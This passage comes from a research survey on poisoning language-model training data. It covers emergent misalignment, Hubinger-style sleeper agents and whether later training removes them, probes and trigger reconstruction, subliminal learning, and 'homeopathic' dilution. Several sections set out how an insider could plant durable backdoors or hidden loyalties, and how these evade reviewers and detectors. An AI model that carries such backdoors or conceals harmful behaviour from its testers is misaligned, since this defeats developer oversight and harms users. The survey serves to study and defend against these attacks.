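MacDiarmid and colleagues nevertheless reported that inoculation cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning, and that Anthropic had begun to use it in training Claude. Dubiński and colleagues offer several possible reasons for this better result. MacDiarmid and colleagues tested their models without the inoculation prompt, so they didn't measure its effect as a trigger. Their models also probably learned from their own answers, and wrote out their reasoning first. When GPT-4.1 learned from false trivia answers that it had written itself, the rate under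 the inoculation prompt fell from 21.6% to 11.6%. In an experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1% when the training data included reasoning and 18.4% when it didn't. Neither change removed the trigger. Dubiński and colleagues also suspect that cheating on coding tasks is easier to inoculate against, because models associate it less strongly with malice than they do insecure code or a Nazi persona.

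### Low rates, incoherent answers and unreliable judges

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers have read too much into these rates. They rescored one set of answers with different judges and slightly different cut-offs, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A difference of a few percentage points between two studies may therefore come entirely from the scoring.

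Some judges agree well with people. Drake and Eberstadt's local judge matched GPT-4o's verdicts on 97.8% of 678 answers and their own verdicts on all of another 100. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), which studied misalignment caused by examples in the prompt rather than by fine-tuning, the judge caught 85% of the answers that people considered misaligned and wrongly flagged about 1% of the others. With such a judge, a model that never misbehaved would have a measured misalignment rate of about 1%. This error is far too small to account for GPT-4o's 20%, but large enough to cast doubt on any result near 1%.

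Gupta and colleagues also found that harmless but odd data can raise the misalignment rate. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on unpopular aesthetic preferences gave a rate of 5.9%, and fine-tuning it on crude toilet humor gave 4.5%. They treat these figures as a baseline for the effect of any unusual data. By that baseline, the original 4.7% for the Qwen coding model might have little to do with security holes. The secure-code control can't rule this out, because secure code isn't odd. The teaching control is better evidence against it, because its data contains the same odd code yet produced almost no misalignment on ordinary questions.

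Damage from fine-tuning may explain some apparent misalignment, but it doesn't seem to explain all of it. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested each for eight kinds of bad behaviour, using about 3,200 test items in all. Coherence fell in every model, by up to 26.5 percentage points. The model most susceptible to misalignment, Ministral-3-14B, also lost 6.7 points on tests of ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. But Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much ability and was far less susceptible. The model organism that was 40% misaligned and 99% coherent is even harder to explain as damage.

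The differences between models are large and mostly unexplained. To compare them, Domingues and colleagues expressed each change as a share of the room that was left for the behaviour to get worse:

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

Here $r$ is the rate of the behaviour before fine-tuning and $r'$ the rate after. The average ranged from 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. The two newest models were the least affected, but Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method may have left much of it unchanged.

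In the same experiments, training on insecure code produced an average rate of 0.00 across the eight models on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, so not every model reproduces the original result. The same training still raised discriminatory answers by 0.18 on the scale above, which would take a model from 20% to about 34%. The eight questions can therefore miss harm that a broader test would find.

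### What a reviewer of the data would see

A reviewer looking for hatred, violence or dangerous advice would find none in the insecure-code dataset. A security engineer could find the vulnerabilities, but might attribute them to a careless author and expect nothing worse than a model that writes careless code. Reviewing the advice datasets would require a different expert for each field. The rows in both kinds of dataset contain a fault that somebody could recognise, but some datasets that shift a model's persona have no such fault, such as the archaic bird names used by Clarke and colleagues.

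Emergent misalignment is a crude tool for an insider. It gives little control over what the model will do, many models hardly show it, and the published experiments used hundreds or thousands of bad rows. If 5% of a dataset is bad, a reviewer who reads 60 random rows has a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad row, but must still recognise it. An insider who wanted a secret loyalty or a password would do better with rows that teach it directly. Emergent misalignment suits an insider who wants sabotage or needs an innocent explanation for every row.

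Emergent misalignment may matter more as a side effect of other tampering and of honest mistakes. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature become more active when only 5% of the data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero, which suggests that activations could help screen data. A developer who finds a batch of faulty rows after training can't assume the surrounding good data has cancelled out their effect, and should test the model on prompts that resemble those rows. Dubiński and colleagues think a tester who hasn't seen the bad data is unlikely to guess the cues that trigger the misalignment, so the developer needs to keep the exact dataset used to train each model.

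## Sleeper agents and what later training removes

A poisoned dataset harms users only if the backdoor survives whatever training comes next, which most of the experiments so far did not test.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) is the best-known evidence that a backdoor can survive further training. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built backdoored versions of Claude and then tried to train the backdoors away.

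### Two backdoors and three treatments

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes one backdoor that made the model write secure code when the prompt stated one year and insert exploitable flaws when it stated the next. The trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, and without it the model behaved much like a clean one. The other backdoor made the model repeat a hostile phrase instead of answering whenever a fixed marker appeared. That behaviour is less realistic but very easy to count.

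Hubinger and colleagues tried three treatments:

- SFT on helpful, honest and harmless answers
- reinforcement learning that rewarded the same qualities
- adversarial training, which searches automatically for prompts that make the model misbehave and then penalises the misbehaviour

None of the later training methods reliably removed the backdoors. Supervised fine-tuning worked best, especially on smaller models, according to the summary in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The backdoors were more persistent in larger models and in models trained with hidden reasoning. After reinforcement learning, one version of the model inserted slightly more flaws into code when triggered than it had before. Hubinger and colleagues thought this might be noise or reflect better coding ability.

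The study shows that a thoroughly trained backdoor can survive later training, but not that a few hundred rows are enough to install such a backdoor. A later attempt at a close replication of the hostile-phrase model used up to 470,000 training samples, half of them with the trigger. That is thousands of times the poison counts in the SFT experiments. Hubinger and colleagues installed the behaviour on purpose, so their results don't show that models become deceptive on their own.

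### How adversarial training can sharpen a trigger

In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this can create a false impression of safety, because the model behaves well in tests but keeps the hidden behaviour.

A small extension of the two-number model shows how this could happen. Let the probability of a German answer be

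$$p = \sigma(a + cs + dm)$$

where $s$ is 1 for any name that resembles Michael, including Michael itself, and $m$ is 1 only for Michael. Suppose poisoning has left $a = -5$, $c = 4$ and $d = 8$. Michael then gets a German answer 99.9% of the time, and Michelle gets one 27% of the time.

A tester finds the problem with Michelle and trains the model to answer her in English. Her rows have $m = 0$, so they lower $a$ and $c$ but don't change $d$. By the time Michelle's rate has fallen to 1%, Michael's is still 97%. The tester has removed the symptom that might have led them to the trigger. If the tester had found Michael, training the model to answer him in English would have lowered $d$ as well.

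The result depends on how strong the backdoor was initially. If $d$ had been 4 instead of 8, Michael's rate would have fallen from 95% to 35% during the same repair. A backdoor that a model has learned only just well enough to work may therefore be much easier to remove than one with a large margin, such as those Hubinger and colleagues trained.

### Replications

Several researchers tried to build similar models and found that ordinary SFT removed the backdoor. Their models were smaller than Hubinger and colleagues', and they used less data to train the backdoors. An Alignment Forum post, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, describes an attempt to settle the matter with five models, based on Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, that gave a hostile phrase every time the trigger appeared.

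The replicators tried two treatments, SFT on ordinary helpful answers and SFT on pirate-style answers to the same questions. For some models, the backdoor training data came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the replicators then deleted that reasoning. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, the algorithms that use a model's errors to update its weights.

| Model | Hidden reasoning | Optimiser | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
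|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

The replicators conclude that robust backdoors are harder to install than the original study suggests. But training on ordinary good answers failed to remove the backdoor from four of their five models, which supports Hubinger and colleagues. The two studies disagree more clearly about what makes a backdoor robust. In the replication, hidden reasoning made backdoors easier to remove, the opposite of what Hubinger and colleagues found, and the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model.

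Pirate training probably works because it changes how the model answers everything, including prompts with the trigger. A backdoored model already answers ordinary prompts well, so training it on more good answers produces small errors and small updates, while training it to talk like a pirate produces large ones. Pirate training did not fully remove the backdoor, which came back when the replicators trained the models to talk normally again. It also lowered the models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, though the replicators think further training would recover most of the loss.

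Some backdoors also came back within a single run of SFT on ordinary answers, after the hostile phrase had become rare or vanished early in the run. The replicators could not explain this or predict when it would happen. A developer who tests a model once, partway through training, could therefore get a misleadingly good result even with the right trigger.

More backdoor training did not always make a backdoor harder to remove. When the replicators treated checkpoints of the 70B models, those with more backdoor training were generally harder to clean. But the 8B model that resisted both treatments had the fewest training samples of the five, about 100,000. Even that is far more than an insider would plausibly plant. Ordinary SFT also removed the backdoors from three models that other people had built, with little loss of ability.

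### Clean training after a small dose of poison

Souly and colleagues' experiments are closer to the insider's case because they used small numbers of poisoned examples. In the Llama runs where the poisoned examples came first, the attack success rate fell to near zero after 100,000 clean examples, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

Clean training weakened backdoors planted during pretraining more slowly. The team poisoned Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, so that a trigger switched its output from English to German, and then continued pretraining on clean text. The backdoor's success rate declined roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further reduction took longer than the last. Backdoors faded at different speeds depending on how the team had mixed the poison into the data, though all had worked almost perfectly at first.

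In one of these runs, the model quickly stopped reacting to phrases that only resembled the trigger, while the backdoor faded slowly. A little clean training after the poisoning can therefore help an insider by removing accidental misfires that might alert a tester.

Data that contradicts the planted behaviour works much faster. Souly and colleagues took GPT-3.5 models that they had poisoned with 90 or 180 examples out of 10,000 and trained them to answer German questions in English. About 100 of these examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%, though not to zero. The examples worked by opposing the response, without containing the trigger. A developer would normally have no reason to write them without already suspecting a problem with German. For a backdoor that switches off refusals, however, ordinary safety training could have the same effect by accident.

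### Rates after each stage

Two papers from October 2026 followed backdoors through several stages of clean training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* planted a backdoor during pretraining, which made an agent download and run an attacker's script. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned finished coding models on 2,345 poisoned examples, each paired with a clean copy, so that a comment in a piece of code made the agent leak credentials.

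The table gives the attack success rate for a single attempt. The first two rows are averages over three training runs, and each of the others comes from 100 test prompts.

| Backdoor | Before clean SFT | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 4B model, ordinary trigger | 3.8% | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Pretraining, 4B model, rare string | 0.0% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
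| Fine-tuning, 3B model | 100% | 8% | Not used | 7% |
| Fine-tuning, 7B model | 100% | 20% | Not used | 20% |
| Fine-tuning, 30B model | 100% | 7% | Not used | 8% |

The pretraining study's headline figure of about 92% is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts ran the script. A single attempt succeeded about half the time. Both figures are relevant because an agent may encounter the same trigger many times.

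SFT had opposite effects in the two studies. The pretrained model could not yet use the chat format, so it could hardly act on the backdoor until SFT trained it to behave as an agent. Tests before SFT would have shown little sign of the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues' models could already use tools, and SFT removed most of their planted behaviour. More of the same SFT reduced it further in the 7B model but did not eliminate it.

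Reinforcement learning changed very little in either study. In a second test by Zhan and colleagues, where the trigger appeared as early as possible in the task, the 30B model's rate rose from 6% to 12%, but the test used only 100 prompts, so the increase could be chance. Planting the backdoor had also cut this model's success on a set of software problems from 33.7% to 6.7%, a drop that anybody who knew the original model would have noticed.

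Larger models kept more of the pretraining backdoor. By the 32-attempt measure with the ordinary trigger, the final rates were 13% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52% for 1.7 billion and 93% for 4 billion, although repeated runs at 1.7 billion ranged from 24% to 84%. Zhan and colleagues' results show no such trend, and the hostile-phrase replication weakly suggests the reverse. It is unclear whether a frontier model would retain more of a backdoor than the models in these studies.

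### Why the stage matters

Zhan and colleagues analyse what one step of clean training does to a backdoor. To a first approximation,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta') \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\, g_{\text{bd}} \cdot g_{\text{clean}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}$ is the model's loss on the planted behaviour, which is low when the backdoor is strong. The weights are $\theta$ before the step and $\theta'$ after it, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The gradients $g_{\text{bd}}$ and $g_{\text{clean}}$ determine how training on the poisoned and the clean data would change the weights. If the gradients point in opposite directions, the last product is negative, so the loss rises and the backdoor weakens. If they are unrelated, the product is close to zero and the backdoor stays.

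The subject of later training matters as well as the amount. This may explain why clean preference training nearly eliminated an SFT backdoor in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, while DPO had no effect on the agent that ran scripts. Their backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and their preference data taught it to refuse them. The agent's DPO data also concerned harmful requests, which have little to do with running a script. That DPO stage was also light, with about 9,400 pairs and a learning rate one-fortieth of the SFT rate.

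An insider can therefore protect a backdoor by putting it in the last dataset, or in an earlier one on a subject that later stages don't cover. Which dataset comes last depends on the developer. Olmo 3 went through two more stages after SFT, but the K2 Team's model went through only a brief preference stage, so the effect of a poisoned SFT row would have been exposed to much less later training in that model.

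In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the falling learning rate made poison added late in training ineffective. Each new training stage usually starts with its own learning rate schedule, so a falling rate protects the end of a stage more than the final dataset as a whole.

An attacker who controls the whole model has more options than one who can only edit dataset rows. Zhan and colleagues prepared their 7B model to resist clean training, which raised the attack's success rate after SFT from 20% to 74%. A base model supplier or an insider who runs training jobs could do this, but a contractor who writes examples could not.

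### Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense in which the defender installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears. The defender hopes that unlearning the known backdoor also removes the unknown one.

The team tested this in 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B working as an agent. The first backdoor's triggers were places, network addresses, languages or formal writing, and the responses included deleting files and transferring money. Installing the second backdoor erased the first in about 56% of cases. In the others, the first survived intact, weakened, or changed so that the old trigger produced the new response. It never survived intact when the two triggers were the same type, such as two places.

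The unlearning step then suppressed most of the remaining backdoors. In 35 of 40 runs, the original backdoor's success rate ended below 5%. Unlearning worked more often when it taught the model to carry on with the user's task (21 of 22 runs) than when it taught the model to announce the trigger and refuse (14 of 18). Teaching the model to carry on lowered its success rate on ordinary tasks by about 4 percentage points.

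Backdoors were harder to erase when several were planted together. In models with two to four backdoors, installing a new one erased only about 36% of the originals, though unlearning the new one left 19 of 21 below 5%. When the defender knew one of the original triggers and trained against it, 8 of the 60 other backdoors still survived.

These results are encouraging for a developer who suspects tampering but can't find the trigger, but they come from a single small model, and all the backdoors linked a simple condition to a fixed action. Huang and colleagues still found traces of the trigger in the internal activity of one treated model, although the model no longer acted on it. Pirate training also left something similar behind, since its effects were reversible.

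### Probes on internal activity

A developer can also look for a backdoor inside the finished model. A linear probe is a simple test on the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. One common kind takes two contrasting sets of text, averages the activations for each, and subtracts:

$$u = \bar{h}_{1} - \bar{h}_{2}, \qquad \text{score}(x) = h(x) \cdot u$$

The vector $u$ is a direction in the model's activity, and the score measures how far a new input $x$ lies along it. MacDiarmid and colleagues tried this method on the sleeper agent models in 2024. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), their probes detected the backdoor even though the text used to build the probes contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

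*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) reports that the probes scored above 99% on AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen input that triggers the backdoor gets a higher score than a randomly chosen input that doesn't. A perfect probe would score 100% and a useless one 50%.

A probe like this flags a triggered input when it arrives, so a developer can't use it to find a backdoor before release unless someone happens to supply the trigger during testing. False alarms could also be a serious problem once the model is in use. Suppose a probe catches 95% of triggered requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If one request in a million contains the trigger, the developer will get more than 10,000 false alarms for each triggered request the probe catches. The probe would be more practical as one signal among several, or for checking a small number of high-stakes actions.

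*Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that a probe shows what information someone can read from a model's activity, but not whether the model uses it. This limitation matters less when the probe serves as an alarm than when it is used to explain how the backdoor works.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Finding the trigger would be more useful, because the developer could then search the dataset for it and identify the poisoned rows. Older methods use gradients to search for text that makes the model misbehave. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Poisoned to Aware* that these methods work only in simple cases or give imprecise answers. The researchers instead try to make the model output its own trigger.

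They measured success by the overlap between a guess $s'$ and the true trigger $s$:

$$\frac{|s' \cap s|}{|s' \cup s|}$$

Each guess at the trigger is scored from 0 (nothing in common with the real trigger) to 1 (a perfect match). Two poisoned models of 7 and 8 billion parameters scored 0 when asked directly for their triggers. A model that has learned to respond to a trigger with a certain behaviour often can't produce the trigger when given the behaviour. Shen and colleagues therefore trained the models on rows with the answer placed before the prompt, but this raised the scores only to 0.02 and 0.04, even when they counted the best of 200 guesses.

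The team then used reinforcement learning. The model proposed a trigger, and the team attached it to ten requests that the model should refuse. The reward was higher when the model complied with more of the requests and when the proposed trigger was short. After little initial progress, the models quite suddenly began to name the right trigger. Further training that paired the recovered triggers with good answers cut attack success by an average of 73%, and a filter based on these triggers recognised triggered inputs with 95.6% accuracy.

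A defender may not have the information this method requires. The defender must know what the backdoor does, because the reward depends on seeing it happen. This is a reasonable assumption for a backdoor that switches off refusals, but not for an unknown loyalty. The defender also needs the original training data, because the reversed rows include the poisoned ones. A developer investigating its own staff would have this data if it had kept the exact dataset, but someone who had downloaded the model would not. Because the method rewards short guesses, it also suits triggers that are a word or phrase better than triggers that depend on the meaning of a whole conversation.

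A search that doesn't find a backdoor's exact trigger can still help an investigator. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a different method on an open reconstruction of the hostile-phrase model. The method's top suggestions were close in meaning to the trigger, though none set off the backdoor. An automatic test would have recorded a failure, but the suggestions would have given an investigator who read them a good idea of where to look in the data.

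### Whether laboratory backdoors are too easy to find

Researchers usually test detectors on backdoors they built themselves, and those may be unusually easy to find. In a set of models from TrojAI, a US government research programme, both the trigger and the response were fixed sequences of tokens. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) notes that this made it easier to build the labelled examples needed to train probes. A defender facing a real insider would not have those labelled examples.

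*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* argues that successful probes have relied on an internal conflict between what a model represents as true and what it says. In a 70-billion-parameter model that was strategically deceiving people, probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 or more. A model that had come to treat the harmful behaviour as right might show no such conflict. The same could be true of a model whose training has worked a secret loyalty into its general judgement. This argument seems less relevant to a model that writes insecure code when the prompt gives one year and secure code when it gives another, since that model has to distinguish the two cases somehow.

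The amount of training also differs. If the sleeper agents' training data was anything like the replication's, their training repeated one sharp distinction many times, which may have left an unusually clear signal in their activations. A backdoor from 50 poisoned rows might leave a fainter signal, but it might also be easier to remove, as Souly and colleagues' results suggest. Testing probes and trigger reconstruction on models trained on so few poisoned rows would be more informative about this threat than further tests on heavily trained sleeper agents.

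## Backdoors from examples that look harmless one by one

A developer can look for a backdoor by reading the training data instead of examining the finished model, but this works only if the rows that created the backdoor look wrong. In several recent experiments, models picked up traits, and even backdoors, from harmless-looking lists of numbers and old names for birds.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

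In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from data unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues reported it in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They fine-tuned a second copy of the same model, the student, on the numbers alone, and the student came to prefer owls too. Code and written-out reasoning also passed on traits. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the same effect in models that process images, where the effect grew stronger with more of the teacher's data.

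The teacher and student usually have to start as the same model. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Telling a model that it loves owls shifts its internal activity in a roughly constant direction, called a steering vector. The shift makes owls more likely in answers about animals, and it also makes some digits slightly more likely than others, for reasons peculiar to that model. A student that starts from the same model can imitate the digits by learning the same shift, which also gives it the preference for owls. In a different model, the shift towards owls affects digits differently, so training on the same numbers doesn't push the student towards owls.

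When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher's activity while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference reached the student. When they added the vector without telling the teacher anything, the student picked up the preference. The shared-model rule has exceptions. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), traits can pass between different models when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) treats all these cases as "covert influence", in which a human reader or an AI judge would find little or no trace of the bias in the training data.

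An insider at a developer can often meet the shared-model condition because developers train models on their own models' outputs. An AI agent that writes training examples for another copy of its base model might pass on a trait without anyone intending it.

### How much data it takes

Subliminal learning can also carry a backdoor. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a teacher to answer in French when the prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained a student on the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names or French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. The rate was 20.2% for female names absent from the teacher's training. In another experiment, students learned from the number sequences of a teacher that cheated at chess. They tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared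 with 10.9% for the original model.

These datasets were large. The French experiment used 90,000 sequences, and the student learned from both the text and the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens. A version that used only text took 4.5 million sequences. An SFT row normally holds only text, so an insider who can edit rows but not the training method would have to rely on text alone, which is the weaker signal.

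*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) traces the difference to noise, because each token in a row is a single draw from the teacher's probabilities. Similarly, someone flipping a coin that lands heads 51% of the time needs about 10,000 flips to be fairly sure it is biased, while someone told the probability knows at once. Chen and colleagues trained only a steering vector in the student. The student recovered the teacher's vector almost exactly from a few hundred sequences when given the full probabilities, but fell well short with text alone, even after tens of thousands of sequences.

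The effect can also be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights, and that with LoRA it depended on how many weights they added. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 12.9% when there was no system prompt.

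Clarke and colleagues got a different result when they fine-tuned all the weights of a Gemma model. All nine runs acquired a backdoor from number lists, though six later lost it completely. LoRA therefore isn't necessary, but a trait learned from such data may be less stable without it.

### Harmless facts that add up to a persona

Weird generalisation, which Betley and colleagues described in December 2025, depends on the meaning of the rows, whereas subliminal learning depends on statistical traces that no reader could see. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on bird names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer in use. The model took on a broad 19th-century persona, even when answering questions unrelated to birds. A persona from pretraining could explain this, as it could explain emergent misalignment, because the person most likely to use those names is someone living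 in the 1830s.

In another of their experiments, training a model on 90 individually harmless examples alone gave it a persona that appeared with or without a trigger. When Betley and colleagues added 3,000 ordinary answers that the model had written itself, the persona appeared only with the trigger. The poisoned examples made up 2.9% of that dataset. GPT-3.5 needed a similar number of openly German answers for its backdoor.

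A reviewer could approve every row of such a dataset because each row reveals little by itself. Suppose each row states one fact about an unnamed person, and each fact is true of one person in ten. No single row identifies the person, but ten such facts, if they are independent, are all true of only one person in ten billion. Fewer than ten billion people are alive today, so the ten rows together can be enough to identify someone. A model trained on all the rows can connect them, but a reviewer who sees a few at a time probably can't.

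Betley and colleagues also described inductive backdoors, in which the model infers the link between trigger and behaviour by generalising, so inputs unlike any in the training data can activate the backdoor. The PoisonBench model that treated 2026 and 2027 like the poisoned years generalised in this way on a small scale. Such backdoors may also evade detectors designed for simpler ones. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) identified internal features common to several kinds of backdoor. In a model with an inductive backdoor that produced biased answers about Israel, those features neither activated strongly nor gave reliable control over the behaviour. Two other features, both specific to Hebrew text and Israel, controlled it.

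The same thing can happen by accident. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a business-skills dataset that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic found after the release that the data had made the model more dishonest.

Ye and colleagues assembled 6,575 datasets that read like ordinary post-training data but have side effects of this kind. They showed machine-learning researchers examples from 64 datasets and asked them to predict a side effect. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier language model was right in 86%, which suggests that AI reviewers could help, although larger models were not reliably better. A reviewer at work would have a harder task than the researchers, who were given a short list of possible behaviours. However, some of the side effects may be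 slight, since a dataset qualified if the behaviour became measurably more common than in the original model and appeared in at least three responses.

### Clean data that makes poison work

In the cases above, poisoned examples worked on their own, and adding clean data at most narrowed the conditions under which they worked. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, the poisoned examples worked only when mixed with clean data. The researchers call this homeopathic learning, after the unsupported belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

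In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues planted the Michael backdoor subliminally. A copy of Qwen3-8B told to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts from a user called Michael. None of the lists contained any German. A student fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered Michael in German. Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A student fine-tuned on the combined set answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered anyone else in German.

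The next table includes this experiment and three others. The rates are for inputs that contain the trigger.

| Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples alone | Rate | With clean examples | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German answers, from number lists | 5,000 | 0% | 5,000 and 100,000 clean | 72.0% |
| 19th-century persona, from old bird names | 600 | 8.1% | 600 and 20,000 clean | 71.9% |
| Misaligned answers, from examples of gaming a grading rule | 970 | 6.7% | 194 and 776 clean | 15.7% |
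| Misread digits, in a small image classifier | 500 | 9.8% | 500 and 9,000 clean | 60.5% |

The bird names came directly from Audubon's book, so that result does not depend on subliminal learning. The size of the effect is uncertain because the AI judge was lenient. Clarke and colleagues checked 220 answers from a Gemma model that the judge had counted as 19th-century, and found a coherent persona in only 55.5% of them. If the same share applies to the Qwen result, the 71.9% falls to about 40%. A stricter reader who checked a smaller sample accepted 27.5%, which would lower it to about 20%. The judge's leniency would also inflate the 8.1%, so the increase is probably real but smaller than measured.

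The third row shows the inoculation-prompt result from the discussion of emergent misalignment. The dataset stayed at 970 examples, so the rate rose because clean examples replaced four-fifths of the poison. The original model's rate was 4.3%, and a student trained only on clean examples reached 5.4%, partly because the team reported each run at its worst point. Compared with these baselines, the poison alone had almost no effect. Under an ordinary system prompt, the mixed student's rate was only 4.5%.

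### What the controls show

Adding clean examples also makes training longer, but the extra training alone did not explain the German result. When Clarke and colleagues trained on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture, the rate of German answers stayed at 0%. Even 100,000 poisoned lists without clean data produced German answers at most 4% of the time. The team ran this check only at the two ends of the range of clean data amounts.

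The trigger was essential. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the examples, the rate fell to 0% in all nine settings they tried, including some where it had been above 90%.

The effect was also strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poison. The student never answered in German when general instruction data replaced all the clean number lists. It did so 10% to 28% of the time when half the lists were replaced, and 34% when none were. In the misalignment experiment, one general instruction dataset gave a rate of 9.7%, while school mathematics problems gave 6.0%, no higher than the poison alone. A developer therefore can't assume that its other data is too different to matter.

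The number of poisoned examples mattered too. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B showed no backdoor at 400 poisoned lists, but the rate was 18% at 500, 33% at 650 and 70% at 1,500. The minimum for Gemma was a few thousand. Far fewer examples, usually 10 to 100, were enough when the rows openly showed the behaviour.

The minimum of about 500 also depends on the training settings. It held when each update used 128 examples, so batches contained just over 0.5 poisoned lists on average. With smaller batches, 500 poisoned lists had no effect, even though training included more updates. Adding clean data could then weaken the backdoor. With 500 poisoned lists, the highest rates in two runs were 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean lists, but 0% and 2% with 200,000. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the backdoor still worked at up to 400,000 clean lists.

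### A regression model of dilution

The two-number model can't produce this effect because its general tendency applies to every prompt, so anything the poison adds to that tendency shows up in a test. Clarke and colleagues trained their student models on number lists and then asked them ordinary questions. A tendency tied to writing number lists would not show up in the answers.

Their explanation is a small regression model with one quantity for the task and another for the trigger. Let $\theta$ be the full strength of the trait that the poisoned examples carry. The student can attribute part of it, $b_{\text{task}}$, to the task and part, $b_{\text{trig}}$, to the trigger. Apart from random noise, training minimises

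$$n_p(\theta - b_{\text{task}} - b_{\text{trig}})^2 + q\,n_c\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + a\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + c\,b_{\text{trig}}^2$$

Here $n_p$ is the number of poisoned examples, $n_c$ is the number of clean ones, and $q$ measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). The first term is the error on the poisoned examples. The second is the error on the clean examples. These have the task but not the trait, so the error on them grows if the student associates the trait with the task.

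The last two terms penalise changes from the original model. The constant $a$ is the penalty for attributing the trait to the task, and $c$ is the penalty for attributing it to the trigger. (This $a$ is unrelated to the one in the two-number model.) Both are in units of examples, so $a$ has the same effect as $a$ extra examples that contain the task without the trait. Clarke and colleagues assume that $c$ is much larger than $a$. The task fills the whole prompt and answer, while the trigger is one name, so attributing the trait to the name requires a larger change to the model.

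At the minimum, a small change in either $b_{\text{task}}$ or $b_{\text{trig}}$ makes no difference to the total. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

$$n_p(\theta - b_{\text{task}} - b_{\text{trig}}) = (a + q\,n_c)\,b_{\text{task}} = c\,b_{\text{trig}}$$

So $b_{\text{task}}$ equals $b_{\text{trig}}$ times $c/(a + q\,n_c)$, and the part of the trait that the student fails to learn equals $b_{\text{trig}}$ times $c/n_p$. Together with $b_{\text{trig}}$ itself, these make up $\theta$. The share of the trait that the student ties to the trigger, $L = b_{\text{trig}}/\theta$, is therefore

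$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

Without clean data, the last fraction is $c/a$, which is large, so $L$ is close to zero. The student has linked the trait almost entirely to the task. Clean examples of the same task penalize that link during training, so the student links the trait to the trigger instead. If the clean data is unrelated to the task, $q$ is 0 and adding more of it has no effect.

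Clarke and colleagues chose $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$ as an illustration. With $q = 1$, the formula gives these values:

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Poison fraction | $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 100% | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 33% | 0.69 |
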